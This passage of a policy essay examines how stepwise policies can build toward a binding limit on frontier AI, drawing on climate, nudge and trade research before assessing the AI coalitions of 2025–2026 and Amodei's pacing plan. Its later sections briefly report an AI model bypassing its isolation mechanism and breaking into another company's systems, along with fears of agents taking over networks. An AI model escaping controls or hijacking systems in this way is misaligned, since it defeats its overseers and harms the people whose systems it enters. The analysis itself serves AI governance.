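Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, turned the idea into a planning method. The planner starts from the strict policy that the goal will eventually require and lists the obstacles to it, such as high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, or fear that other countries will free-ride. The planner then chooses today's policies to remove those obstacles. The article's two cases are Germany and California.

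Germany's solar law of 2000 guaranteed a fixed price, usually for 20 years, to anyone who generated renewable electricity. Households, farmers and local cooperatives bought panels, so people across the country had money at stake in the policy. Renewables supplied about 6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2000 and more than half by 2023. In 2020 Germany passed a law to close its coal power stations by 2038, and in 2021 it put a price on carbon from heating and motor fuels.

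California had regulated air pollution and energy efficiency for decades before it passed a broad climate law in 2006, so it already had experienced officials. It also had companies that expected to profit from the law. In 2010 oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend it. Clean-technology investors helped fund the opposing campaign, and about 62 per cent of voters rejected the measure. The state opened its carbon market soon afterwards and has since extended it to 2045.

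These are two of the most successful cases. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading to carbon pricing. The order alone doesn't show that the early policies caused the later ones. Most governments would start with the cheap and popular measures anyway, and a country with many green voters is likely to adopt both those measures and carbon pricing.

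Subsidies have also failed to lead to carbon pricing, or even to last. Meckling suggested that a lack of strong local environmental policies may have contributed to the failure of ambitious emissions programmes, and his co-author Nina Kelsey pointed to the failed carbon-market plans in Australia and in the US Congress. Yet Australia had required electricity suppliers to buy renewable power since 2001, and it still repealed its carbon price in 2014, after two years. In 2022 the US Congress relied on incentives alone, passing large tax credits for clean energy. Much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and 18 House Republicans asked their leader in 2024 to keep some of the credits. But Congress cut back most of the credits for wind, solar and electric cars in 2025.

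Three years may have been too short for the new industries to become powerful, whereas German solar owners had two decades. A planner with little time can't count on supporters who will take ten years to appear.

### Small measures that reduce support for large ones

In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on whether a mild policy weakens support for a strong one. The strong policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in the first two experiments. The mild policy was a "nudge", which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to decide. It would have enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

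Some participants could adopt the tax or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up one policy to get the other. The last row of the table compares people who decided on the tax first with those who decided on the nudge first.

| Experiment | Supported the tax without the mild measure | Supported the tax with it |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
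| Repeat, 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the tax's costs, 399 people | 46% | 38% |
| Second repeat stressing the costs, about 400 people | 45% | 26% |
| Same tax with an unrelated nudge on pensions, about 400 people | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, 321 people | 76% | 59% |

The second and third results could each be chance, but the experiments together show a clear effect. It appeared even among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. The unrelated nudge made no difference, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a cheaper way to solve the same problem. Participants in the first test rated the nudge as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

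That mistake was easy to correct. In the last experiment, 60 per cent supported the tax after deciding on the nudge. Support was 72 per cent when the researchers also told people how little the nudge would achieve, and 73 per cent when they explained that the revenue could reduce other taxes. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge. A government can therefore announce a small step along with an estimate of how far the country will still be from the goal.

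People's own efforts can have a similar effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan ran a national electricity-saving campaign, which the political scientist Seth Werfel used as the setting for a survey of about 12,000 people. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that the half who ticked off their energy-saving actions on a checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax than those who saw no checklist. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, which suggests that support falls only when people feel they have done enough. Werfel also tested whether people opposed the tax because the checklist made them feel virtuous, but the result was inconclusive.

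*Crowding out*, a New Zealand study by Landcare Research, found a similar effect among 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home lowered their support for climate policy in farming.

By contrast, *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only when the policy appeared to put its costs on individuals instead of industry. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

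These surveys recorded people's opinions within minutes, and most respondents had gained only a sense of progress from the small measure, whereas German households with solar panels had gained an income. In the same country, a small step can reduce public demand soon afterwards and still build organised support over the following years. The checklist reduced demand without building support, because filling it in gave nobody a business to defend.

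### Building blocks and stumbling blocks in trade

Trade economists have argued about early steps since 1991, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional deals serve as "building blocks of, rather than stumbling blocks to, GATT-wide free trade". Baldwin (2008) recounts in *Big-Think Regionalism* that Paul Krugman feared such deals could upset the balance of interests behind the world trade system. Larry Summers thought they were as likely to speed up general liberalisation as to slow it down.

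Regional deals are an exception to the most-favoured-nation rule. In a free trade area, members remove most tariffs on one another's goods, but each sets its own tariffs on goods from outside. Members of a customs union also remove most tariffs on one another's goods, but they set common tariffs on goods from outside.

A regional deal can lead to wider free trade. Suppose an outside country sells shirts for 100, a neighbour sells them for 108, and the importing country charges a tariff of 15 on both. Shops buy the outsider's shirts for 115, and the government collects 15 on each. If a deal removes the tariff on the neighbour's shirts, shops switch to them and pay 108. Shops save 7 per shirt but the government loses 15, so the country is worse off by 8. Economists call this "trade diversion". The government can reverse this loss by cutting its tariff on the outsider to 7, because shops will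 then switch back to the outsider's shirts at 107.

Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, studied ten Latin American countries and 100 industries between 1990 and 2001. When a country gave a partner tariff-free access in an industry where its general tariff was 15 per cent, it tended to lower its tariff on outsiders by more than three percentage points afterwards.

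The same pattern could appear without any effect of the regional deal if some industries are easier to open to everybody. But outside tariffs fell more where the partner was a major supplier, as the shirt example would predict. Customs unions showed no significant effect. Two blocs in the sample, Mercosur and the Andean Pact, switched from free trade areas to customs unions in 1995, and a general trend towards open markets would have continued after the switch.

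Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, found the reverse for the United States. In the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that ended in 1994, the country made smaller tariff cuts on goods it already imported under preferential deals. Limão argues that the United States gave these preferences in exchange for something else, such as help against drug trafficking. If the general tariff on flowers is 15 per cent, a favoured country that exports them duty-free has a 15-point advantage over its rivals. A general cut to 5 per cent would shrink that advantage by two thirds, and the favoured country might stop helping.

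Karacaovali and Limao (2008) found the same for the European Union's preferential deals, except those with partners that later became full members. That exception makes sense if full members get many benefits that don't depend on keeping outsiders' tariffs high.

Freund and Ornelas (2009), in *Regional Trade Agreements*, give two reasons for the conflicting results. The Latin American countries had higher tariffs, so they lost more from trade diversion and gained more by ending it. They also mostly exchanged market access for market access. Freund and Ornelas also report a study of ten South-East Asian countries that found an even larger effect than in Latin America. They were not neutral, because they had co-written the Latin American study, but later work by others partly supports them.

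Kuenzel and Sharma (2021), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, used worldwide data for 2000 to 2011. When the share of a product's imports coming from regional partners was ten percentage points higher, a country lowered its tariff on everyone else by about 0.4 points. The effect was similar for large and small importers, but again not significant for customs unions. The average share of imports from partners rose by about ten points over the period, so the implied fall in tariffs was small.

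Even a large fall would not settle Bhagwati's question, because a country can lower its own tariffs and still lose interest in a world agreement. Freund and Ornelas conceded that nobody had properly tested whether regional deals undermine the general system. Gonciarz and Verbeet (2025) calculated in *Over 80 per cent of global merchandise trade is on most-favoured-nation basis* that more than 80 per cent of goods trade still took place on those terms by January 2025, so regional deals had not replaced the general system. The United States then put new tariffs on most of its trading partners, breaking with the most-favoured-nation rule more openly than any regional deal had.

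### Who would gain from the next step

The theorists Philip Levy and Pravin Krishna explained in the late 1990s how a regional deal could turn its own members against wider free trade. Suppose car makers earn 2 under today's tariffs and would earn 4 under worldwide free trade, so they support a world agreement. A regional deal then lets them sell in a neighbouring country while tariffs still protect them from everyone else, and they earn 6. They now oppose the world agreement because it would cut their earnings to 4.

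German solar companies were in the opposite position. Their subsidies gave them a business, and a carbon price would make their coal-burning competitors more expensive. A planner can make the same comparison for every group that could block the next step. If a group earns more at the present stage than it would at the goal, the step has created an opponent of the goal, even if the step is popular today.

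A club can grow because outsiders lose by staying out. In Baldwin's "domino" theory, a trade bloc takes sales from exporters in outside countries, who then press their governments to join. Each new member increases the losses of those still outside. The bloc can grow until it includes nearly every country, but it stops growing if members can refuse applicants. In Sang-Seung Yi's 1996 model, customs unions similarly lead to global free trade if membership is open, but can block it if membership is closed.

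### Signs that a route has stalled

The planner should start checking as soon as the first step is complete, and people outside the project should be able to see the results. The stop-or-continue tests used for spending are too narrow for this, because a project can pass every technical test while losing its political support.

| What to check | Sign of a stall | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold and time left | The current pace would miss the deadline | Speed up, if a faster pace is feasible |
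| Cost of the next step | The same step costs as much as it did a few years ago | Find the main obstacle and aim the next step at it |
| Members' support for enlargement | Members delay applicants or invent new conditions | Use fixed entry criteria and put an end date on privileges |
| Definition of the milestones | A target becomes easier after members miss it | Restore the old target or publish progress against both |

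A coalition's average growth can hide a recent slowdown. Suppose a coalition needs members with 70 per cent of the world's production of some good, has reached 40 per cent and has six years left. It must add an average of five percentage points a year. If it gained nine, six and three points in the last three years, its average of six is above the required rate, but at the latest pace it would end at 58 per cent.

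A coalition that is growing slowly may also be close to a tipping point. In the earlier example of a club that restricted trade with outsiders, the three founders attracted no new members, but small payments to two more states would have brought in all the rest. Before declaring a stall, the planner should check whether a tipping point is close and whether anyone will pay to reach it.

The cost of successive steps is a poor guide to whether further steps are getting easier, because the most willing members usually join first. Tracking the cost of one particular step over time is more informative. If a reluctant country would have needed 30 units of aid to join three years ago and would need 20 now, the route is working, even if the last country to join needed only 5. If the figure hasn't changed, the earlier steps may have dealt with the wrong obstacle. For example, cheaper solar panels do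 little to win over a coal region worried about jobs.

The planner can judge support for enlargement by how long applicants wait and whether members make demands unrelated to the goal. North Macedonia applied to join the European Union in 2004. Greece held up the talks over the country's name, and after they settled that dispute, Bulgaria blocked the talks over history and language. Members find it harder to obstruct applicants over unrelated demands if the founding agreement admits any state that meets published conditions.

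An end date on privileges also helps, because it gives members less reason to resist a wider agreement. If the car makers' regional protection were due to expire in five years, they would have less to lose from a world agreement. Privileged access to advanced chips could give members of an AI club the same interest in keeping others out.

Changing a milestone can be legitimate when new evidence moves the threshold, as it did when engineers brought forward the dates for raising London's river walls. A useful test is whether the planner would have made the change even if members had met the original target. Publishing progress under both the old and new definitions shows how much of the apparent progress comes from the change.

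Governments launched the Doha Round of trade talks in 2001, planning to agree on farming, industrial goods and services together by the start of 2005. They missed that deadline, and in 2013 they settled on a much smaller package, mainly about customs procedures. The package was useful, but two years later governments could not agree on whether to continue the round. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, notes that many people have since turned to agreements among smaller groups of willing countries.

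### Giving up the steps for one large commitment

If the step-by-step route has stalled and the responses in the table haven't worked, the planner may do better to propose the whole commitment at once. This worked in the Uruguay Round of trade talks. In the previous round, which ended in 1979, governments wrote separate codes on subjects such as subsidies, and each country chose which to sign. Most developing countries signed few or none. The Uruguay Round negotiators put nearly everything into a single package that countries had to accept or reject as a whole. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Nearly all of the old agreement's members accepted.

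That success depended partly on the earlier steps. Decades of tariff cuts had given countries market access they depended on, and the two dominant markets could take it away. The Doha Round used the same all-or-nothing rule without a comparable threat. India, Brazil and China also had more bargaining power by then, and a dispute over farm trade held up everything else.

Whether to switch depends on the chances of success and on what a failed attempt would destroy. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the existing partial agreements are worth 10. Continuing in steps has only a 5 per cent chance of reaching the goal in time, so it is worth

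0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5

If a failed attempt at the large commitment would destroy the partial agreements, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 14.5 per cent. If the agreements would survive, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. The planner should therefore try to keep them in force during the larger negotiation. For a pure threshold goal, partial agreements have no value of their own, so the planner can choose whichever route is more likely to reach the goal in time.

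As with the Thames barrier, the latest safe date for switching depends on how long the large commitment would take to negotiate and carry out. That date is easier to set at the beginning, before anyone's job depends on continuing the steps.

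## Judging the AI coalitions and partial agreements of 2025 and 2026

Between late 2025 and December 2026, governments and companies founded, enlarged or proposed several coalitions on advanced AI. Some deal with safety, others with chip supplies or economic development. None limits the development of frontier AI, but each could be a first step towards such a limit or a substitute for it. Four questions help to judge which it is. What threshold is the coalition meant to reach? Do its members include those who could meet that threshold or stop it from being met? What would lead others to join? And what would make its commitments binding?

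Figures on computing power give a rough answer to the question about members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which attributes about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and about 15 per cent to China. That leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. A coalition of every country except China could therefore cover about 85 per cent, while a coalition of every country except the United States could cover only about 25 per cent. The United States and China alone could cover about 90 per cent.

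If a limit needed 90 per cent of computing power, either the United States or China could block it, however many other countries joined. If it needed 80 per cent, only the United States could block it, although China could keep developing frontier models outside the agreement.

### Like-minded clubs and open organisations

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, distinguish two approaches to membership. A like-minded club admits states that already share certain values, such as democracy and human rights, and accepts a smaller membership because its members can agree on rules more easily. An open organisation admits any sovereign state and accepts vaguer commitments in return for more members.

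Guey and his co-authors compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements. They scored the emphasis that each founding text puts on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2 to +3. The four bodies that screen members by their values scored between −1.5 and −1, while the four open to every state scored between 0 and +2.

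This pattern is partly a product of the formula. It subtracts safety from development, so a body that cared strongly about both would score near the middle, and the scores can't show that states have to choose between them. The sample is also small, and the researchers picked it from more than a hundred bodies. But a UN consultation found a similar pattern. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A founder who wants many governments to sign quickly therefore has good reason to offer them help with development.

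### Pax Silica

Pax Silica grew quickly by offering supply security rather than safety. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten more signatories joined at a second summit in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan, which brought the total to 24.

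The group's own goal has a threshold. Its members must be able to supply every critical input between them, because a chip factory that lacks one essential material or machine can't produce chips. The enlargement helped because the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Chile is a major producer of lithium. The hardest gap to fill is refined rare earths, most of which come from China.

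The money is modest so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, so the total can't exceed $150 million. The plan is to build a platform that verifies where chips and minerals came from and speeds them through customs. The rollout is staged, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports and expanding to other members if the pilot succeeds.

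Members also hope for access to American technology. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. The Brookings report *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Participants at a Brookings forum in July observed that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A guarantee could be a strong reason to join, because outsiders wouldn't have one. But several participants questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public plan.

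This growth does not by itself bring a limit on frontier AI closer. The June summit also produced a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, signed by the United States and 34 other countries, and secure supplies of chips make it easier to build large data centres. The number of Pax Silica members therefore measures progress only on supply chains. Similarly, ratifications by states without nuclear programmes were a poor measure of progress towards the test-ban treaty.

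### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI capacity and close what they call the "intelligence gap".

Guey and colleagues, whose coding predates the signing, give WAICO the highest possible score for breadth because any sovereign state may join. But the 29 founders make up about 15 per cent of UN members, and participants at the Brookings forum noted that they include no Western countries and few African ones. WAICO was also described at the forum as more "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

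WAICO's main goal has no obvious membership threshold. If it trains engineers in five countries, those countries benefit even if nobody else joins. It can be useful at its present size, unlike a treaty that works only if seven of ten states join.

WAICO membership adds little, though, unless it brings equipment, training or money, because countries can use China's freely downloadable AI models without joining. According to some of the forum's participants, China has delivered more help through those models than through diplomatic promises.

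Limiting frontier AI would be a very different task for such an organisation. The action plan that China published with its proposal includes "safety and controllability" among its principles, so a later safety agreement would have some basis in the existing texts. But Guey and colleagues found that WAICO had no specified budget or voting rules when they wrote. Both would matter a great deal if members had to decide who was breaking a limit.

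### Rival clubs and the countries between them

It is unclear whether Pax Silica and WAICO could eventually merge or at least agree on a common rule. So far their overlap consists mainly of Kazakhstan, which joined both. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would discourage countries from joining both. In the draft, the department tells the 35 signatories of the June statement that a country can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China. Reuters could not establish whether American officials would send it, and the State Department declined to comment.

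Such a condition can strengthen one club while making a wider agreement harder. Suppose a country would gain 3 from joining the American group and 2 from joining the Chinese one. If it can belong to both, it gains 5. If it has to choose, it picks the American group, and the Chinese group loses a member that could have carried ideas and technical standards between the two. The American group keeps its member, but neither group gains any of the other leader's computing power.

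The clubs' entry rules are another obstacle to a merger. A merged organisation would have to drop the like-minded states' test of values or apply it to governments that joined WAICO because it had no such test. The two leading powers would also have to share decisions that each now dominates in its own group. Open membership helped blocs keep growing in the trade models discussed earlier, but it makes little difference if the largest outsider doesn't want to join. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that in February the American delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

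The countries between the two powers have some leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, memory chips and materials that American companies need. These suppliers could matter far more to a limit based on computing power than their own share of computing power suggests, because a developer can't expand for long without new chips. Brookings advises them not to use this position as a threat, since doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

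Middle powers have so far mostly run separate national programmes. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing AI for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it will depend on American export decisions. The European Union opened a tender in July for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion in public money. By comparison, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

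Brookings proposes that the governments pool these efforts and buy from one another's companies, to keep their countries from becoming too dependent on either power. It estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The proposal is therefore also a threshold goal. A coalition that reached that threshold might bargain more effectively for a safety agreement, or it might add another group of frontier developers that the agreement would have to cover.

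### Common measurements and trusted partners

The body most closely connected to safety is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, members have tested the same models, often in several languages, and compared their methods.

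Common methods matter because small differences in testing method can reverse a result. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 30 per cent success rate, while one that allows five independent attempts will report 83 per cent, because the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If a treaty restricted models that succeed more than half the time, the two institutes would disagree about whether the restriction applied.

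Choosing a measurement method is a coordination problem, like Green's case of carbon accounting, so the network doesn't need penalties to get members to adopt the same one. For the same reason, agreeing on measurement is a weak test of whether members would accept restraint. The network's new name omits the word "safety", which fits its narrower task.

The network's members include the United States, where most leading developers are based, but not China. Its institutes also need developers' consent to see unreleased models. The American institute announced agreements for such access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that wanted to evade a limit would be the least likely to consent. Participants at the Brookings forum complained of limited visibility into how companies manage risks internally, and generally agreed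 that independent evaluation had to extend beyond the government institutes.

Another idea is to form a circle of "trusted partners" around the G7. This like-minded club could share test results or access to models that its members wouldn't give to everyone. But for a limit on frontier AI, it matters who has the computing power as well as whom the G7 trusts. The G7 can bring in useful partners, as it did at its June summit in Évian, where France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions and leaders met the heads of several AI companies. However, the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, even though officials had updated it only the month before.

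### The White House Accord

The most specific commitments come from companies. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The text is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

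Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four measures. Each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a team responsible for those controls, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The companies already had some of these. OpenAI, for example, had a mechanism to isolate models from the internet, but one of its models bypassed the mechanism and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

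The Accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

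Some of these are good milestones. Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor, if it publishes the name. Internal standards that each company writes for itself are much harder to check. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet all of its own deadlines without anyone testing its controls. The signatories have not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Semafor's coverage.

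The Accord can still do some good with incomplete membership. Suppose eight companies hold dangerous models, and each has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year without a serious escape or leak. The chance that all eight do so is 66 per cent. If better controls raise six of the companies to 99 per cent, the combined chance rises to 85 per cent. If all eight improved, it would be 92 per cent. The six can therefore reduce the danger substantially on their own, although the other two would account for most of the remaining risk.

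Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the Accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Chinese developers are also outside it. The Accord gives none of these companies a strong reason to join, since signatories get little beyond a better reputation and a seat at the regular meetings where they will discuss standards. According to the reports Stan's article draws on, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text. A rule that companies helped to write is easier for them to accept and less likely to ask for anything they strongly oppose.

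Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stronger. The people involved disagree about whether anything stronger is needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord could reduce support for a law if legislators agree with Sacks, as the green nudge did for a carbon tax. If they agree with Amodei, they could use the auditors' first findings to decide what a law should require.

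Several changes would strengthen the commitments. The government could buy AI services only from companies whose auditors had confirmed their controls, which would also give Microsoft and Amazon a reason to sign. The companies could let auditors publish their main conclusions without prior approval. Congress could require the audits by law. As of early December, the pledges were still voluntary.

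### The US–China hotline and Britain's planned compact

The only arrangement now under way that directly joins the two countries with most of the computing power is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to establish it during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. Amodei (2026), who had proposed cooperation with China as part of a three-step plan for slowing AI development, welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

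A hotline needs only two participants, and neither can benefit without the other, so free-riding is less of a problem than it is for a limit. The difficulty is getting each side to use it. A government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to its main rival, and it may not know about an accident inside a private company until much later. Either side may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

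The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some of their messages had taken hours to arrive. Less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. This sequence is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaty, because the crisis had made both governments more interested in a hotline and a test ban.

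An AI hotline would commit the two sides more firmly if they agreed in advance which incidents to report and how soon. They could start with events that threaten both, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control and spreads across foreign networks. Regular test calls would at least show whether officials on both sides answer.

Britain has proposed a much broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

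The G20 is a promising forum because it includes the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. But it decides by consensus, so the least willing member can limit what the group agrees to. In December 2026 the compact was still a plan with no signatories. Whether it could support a limit will depend on details negotiators have yet to settle, such as who carries out the independent checks and what happens when a developer fails one.

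The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out the G7's trusted partners, which had no separate membership to assess.

| Arrangement | Goal | Members | Missing for a frontier limit | Main attraction | What holds members to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement network | Common test methods | 10 founding members | China | Comparable results | Usefulness of a shared method |
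| Pax Silica | Secure supply chains | 24 signatories | China | Supplies; hope of access to US technology | Non-binding declaration |
| WAICO | Wider access to AI | 29 founders | United States | Help with AI capacity | Founding agreement with few clear duties |
| White House Accord | Safer company practices | 6 companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | Reputation; a say in standards | Voluntary deadlines |
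| US–China hotline | Warning of incidents | United States, China | Any limit on development | Earlier warning | Each side's need for the other |
| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI | None yet | Agreed text | Still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated |

### The case for building the parts now

Supporters of these bodies can argue that it is unfair to judge them as if they were already limits. A future agreement would need tests, trained staff and officials who know whom to call, and it could get these from existing bodies, much as the Kigali negotiators relied on the Montreal Protocol. One speaker at the Brookings forum similarly suggested that the UN, like an orchestra conductor, coordinate existing institutions rather than create new ones. Participants also saw growing agreement on which risks matter, partly because the UN panel and the separate *International AI Safety Report*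 identify many of the same ones.

Several of the parts could make a limit easier to run. The measurement network could supply the test for which models a limit covers. Pax Silica's platform could help inspectors trace advanced chips, although they would need other tools to find out what the chips are doing. Auditors hired under the Accord will learn how frontier developers work, which few outsiders now know. All three are easier to develop before a crisis than during one.

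The argument is weaker for bodies whose members would lose something in a wider agreement. If Pax Silica gives its members privileged access to American models, they may not want China to get the same access in return for accepting a limit. Several participants at the forum warned that Pax Silica and WAICO together could encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two sides. Channels between the United States and China may therefore help more in reaching a future limit than a dozen new members in either body.

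The same participants doubted in July that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two powers first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving freely downloadable models. The hotline is a small example of such cooperation, but most of the scheduled diplomacy moves more slowly than the technology. The UN panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months. The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027, the only further session in its present mandate. If that pace of doubling continued, the tasks would become 2.7 to 5.7 times as long in the ten months between the two meetings.

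## Planning a stepwise route to a limit on frontier AI

Several people have proposed routes from today's voluntary arrangements to a real limit on frontier AI. They disagree about who should go first and what would get the rest to join. All the routes depend on how much time is left, and two models published in 2026 help show what can be done in that time.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps for slowing AI development. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two before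 models became critically capable would let researchers make them much safer.

The first step is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banks already have similar resident supervisors. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work there. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would follow.

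Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law may prohibit such agreements between rivals. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

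*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the four levels of agreement with China that he described, from easiest to hardest. The table adds the evaluators and compares what each measure would achieve with few or many participants.

| Measure | Value if only some take part | Who is needed for the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | High for each company that admits them | Any company |
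| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Some, but one capable model without safeguards could undo it | Every developer with a capable model |
| Tests before release | High for the models tested | Every developer with a dangerous model |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Lasts until outsiders catch up | Nearly all major developers |
| Full pacing, or a pause | Lasts until outsiders catch up | Nearly all major developers |

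The easiest agreement to reach differs from the one that works best with few members. Governments can readily agree to ban AI help with biological weapons because none of them wants terrorists to have it, but the ban works only if almost everyone joins. The best early steps are to establish evaluators and tests, which are useful immediately and supply the measurements a speed limit would need.

A mild speed limit can start with fewer members than a pause. Suppose the leading companies are six months ahead of their rivals, and neither side learns from the other. If the leaders stop, the rivals catch up in six months. If the leaders slow to three quarters of the rivals' pace, catching up takes 24 months. Amodei makes a related argument about governments, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped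 missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and would govern the overall pace of frontier development. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anyone who believes safety requires a complete halt will need a different route, or at least a different final step.

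### Buying the ability to slow down

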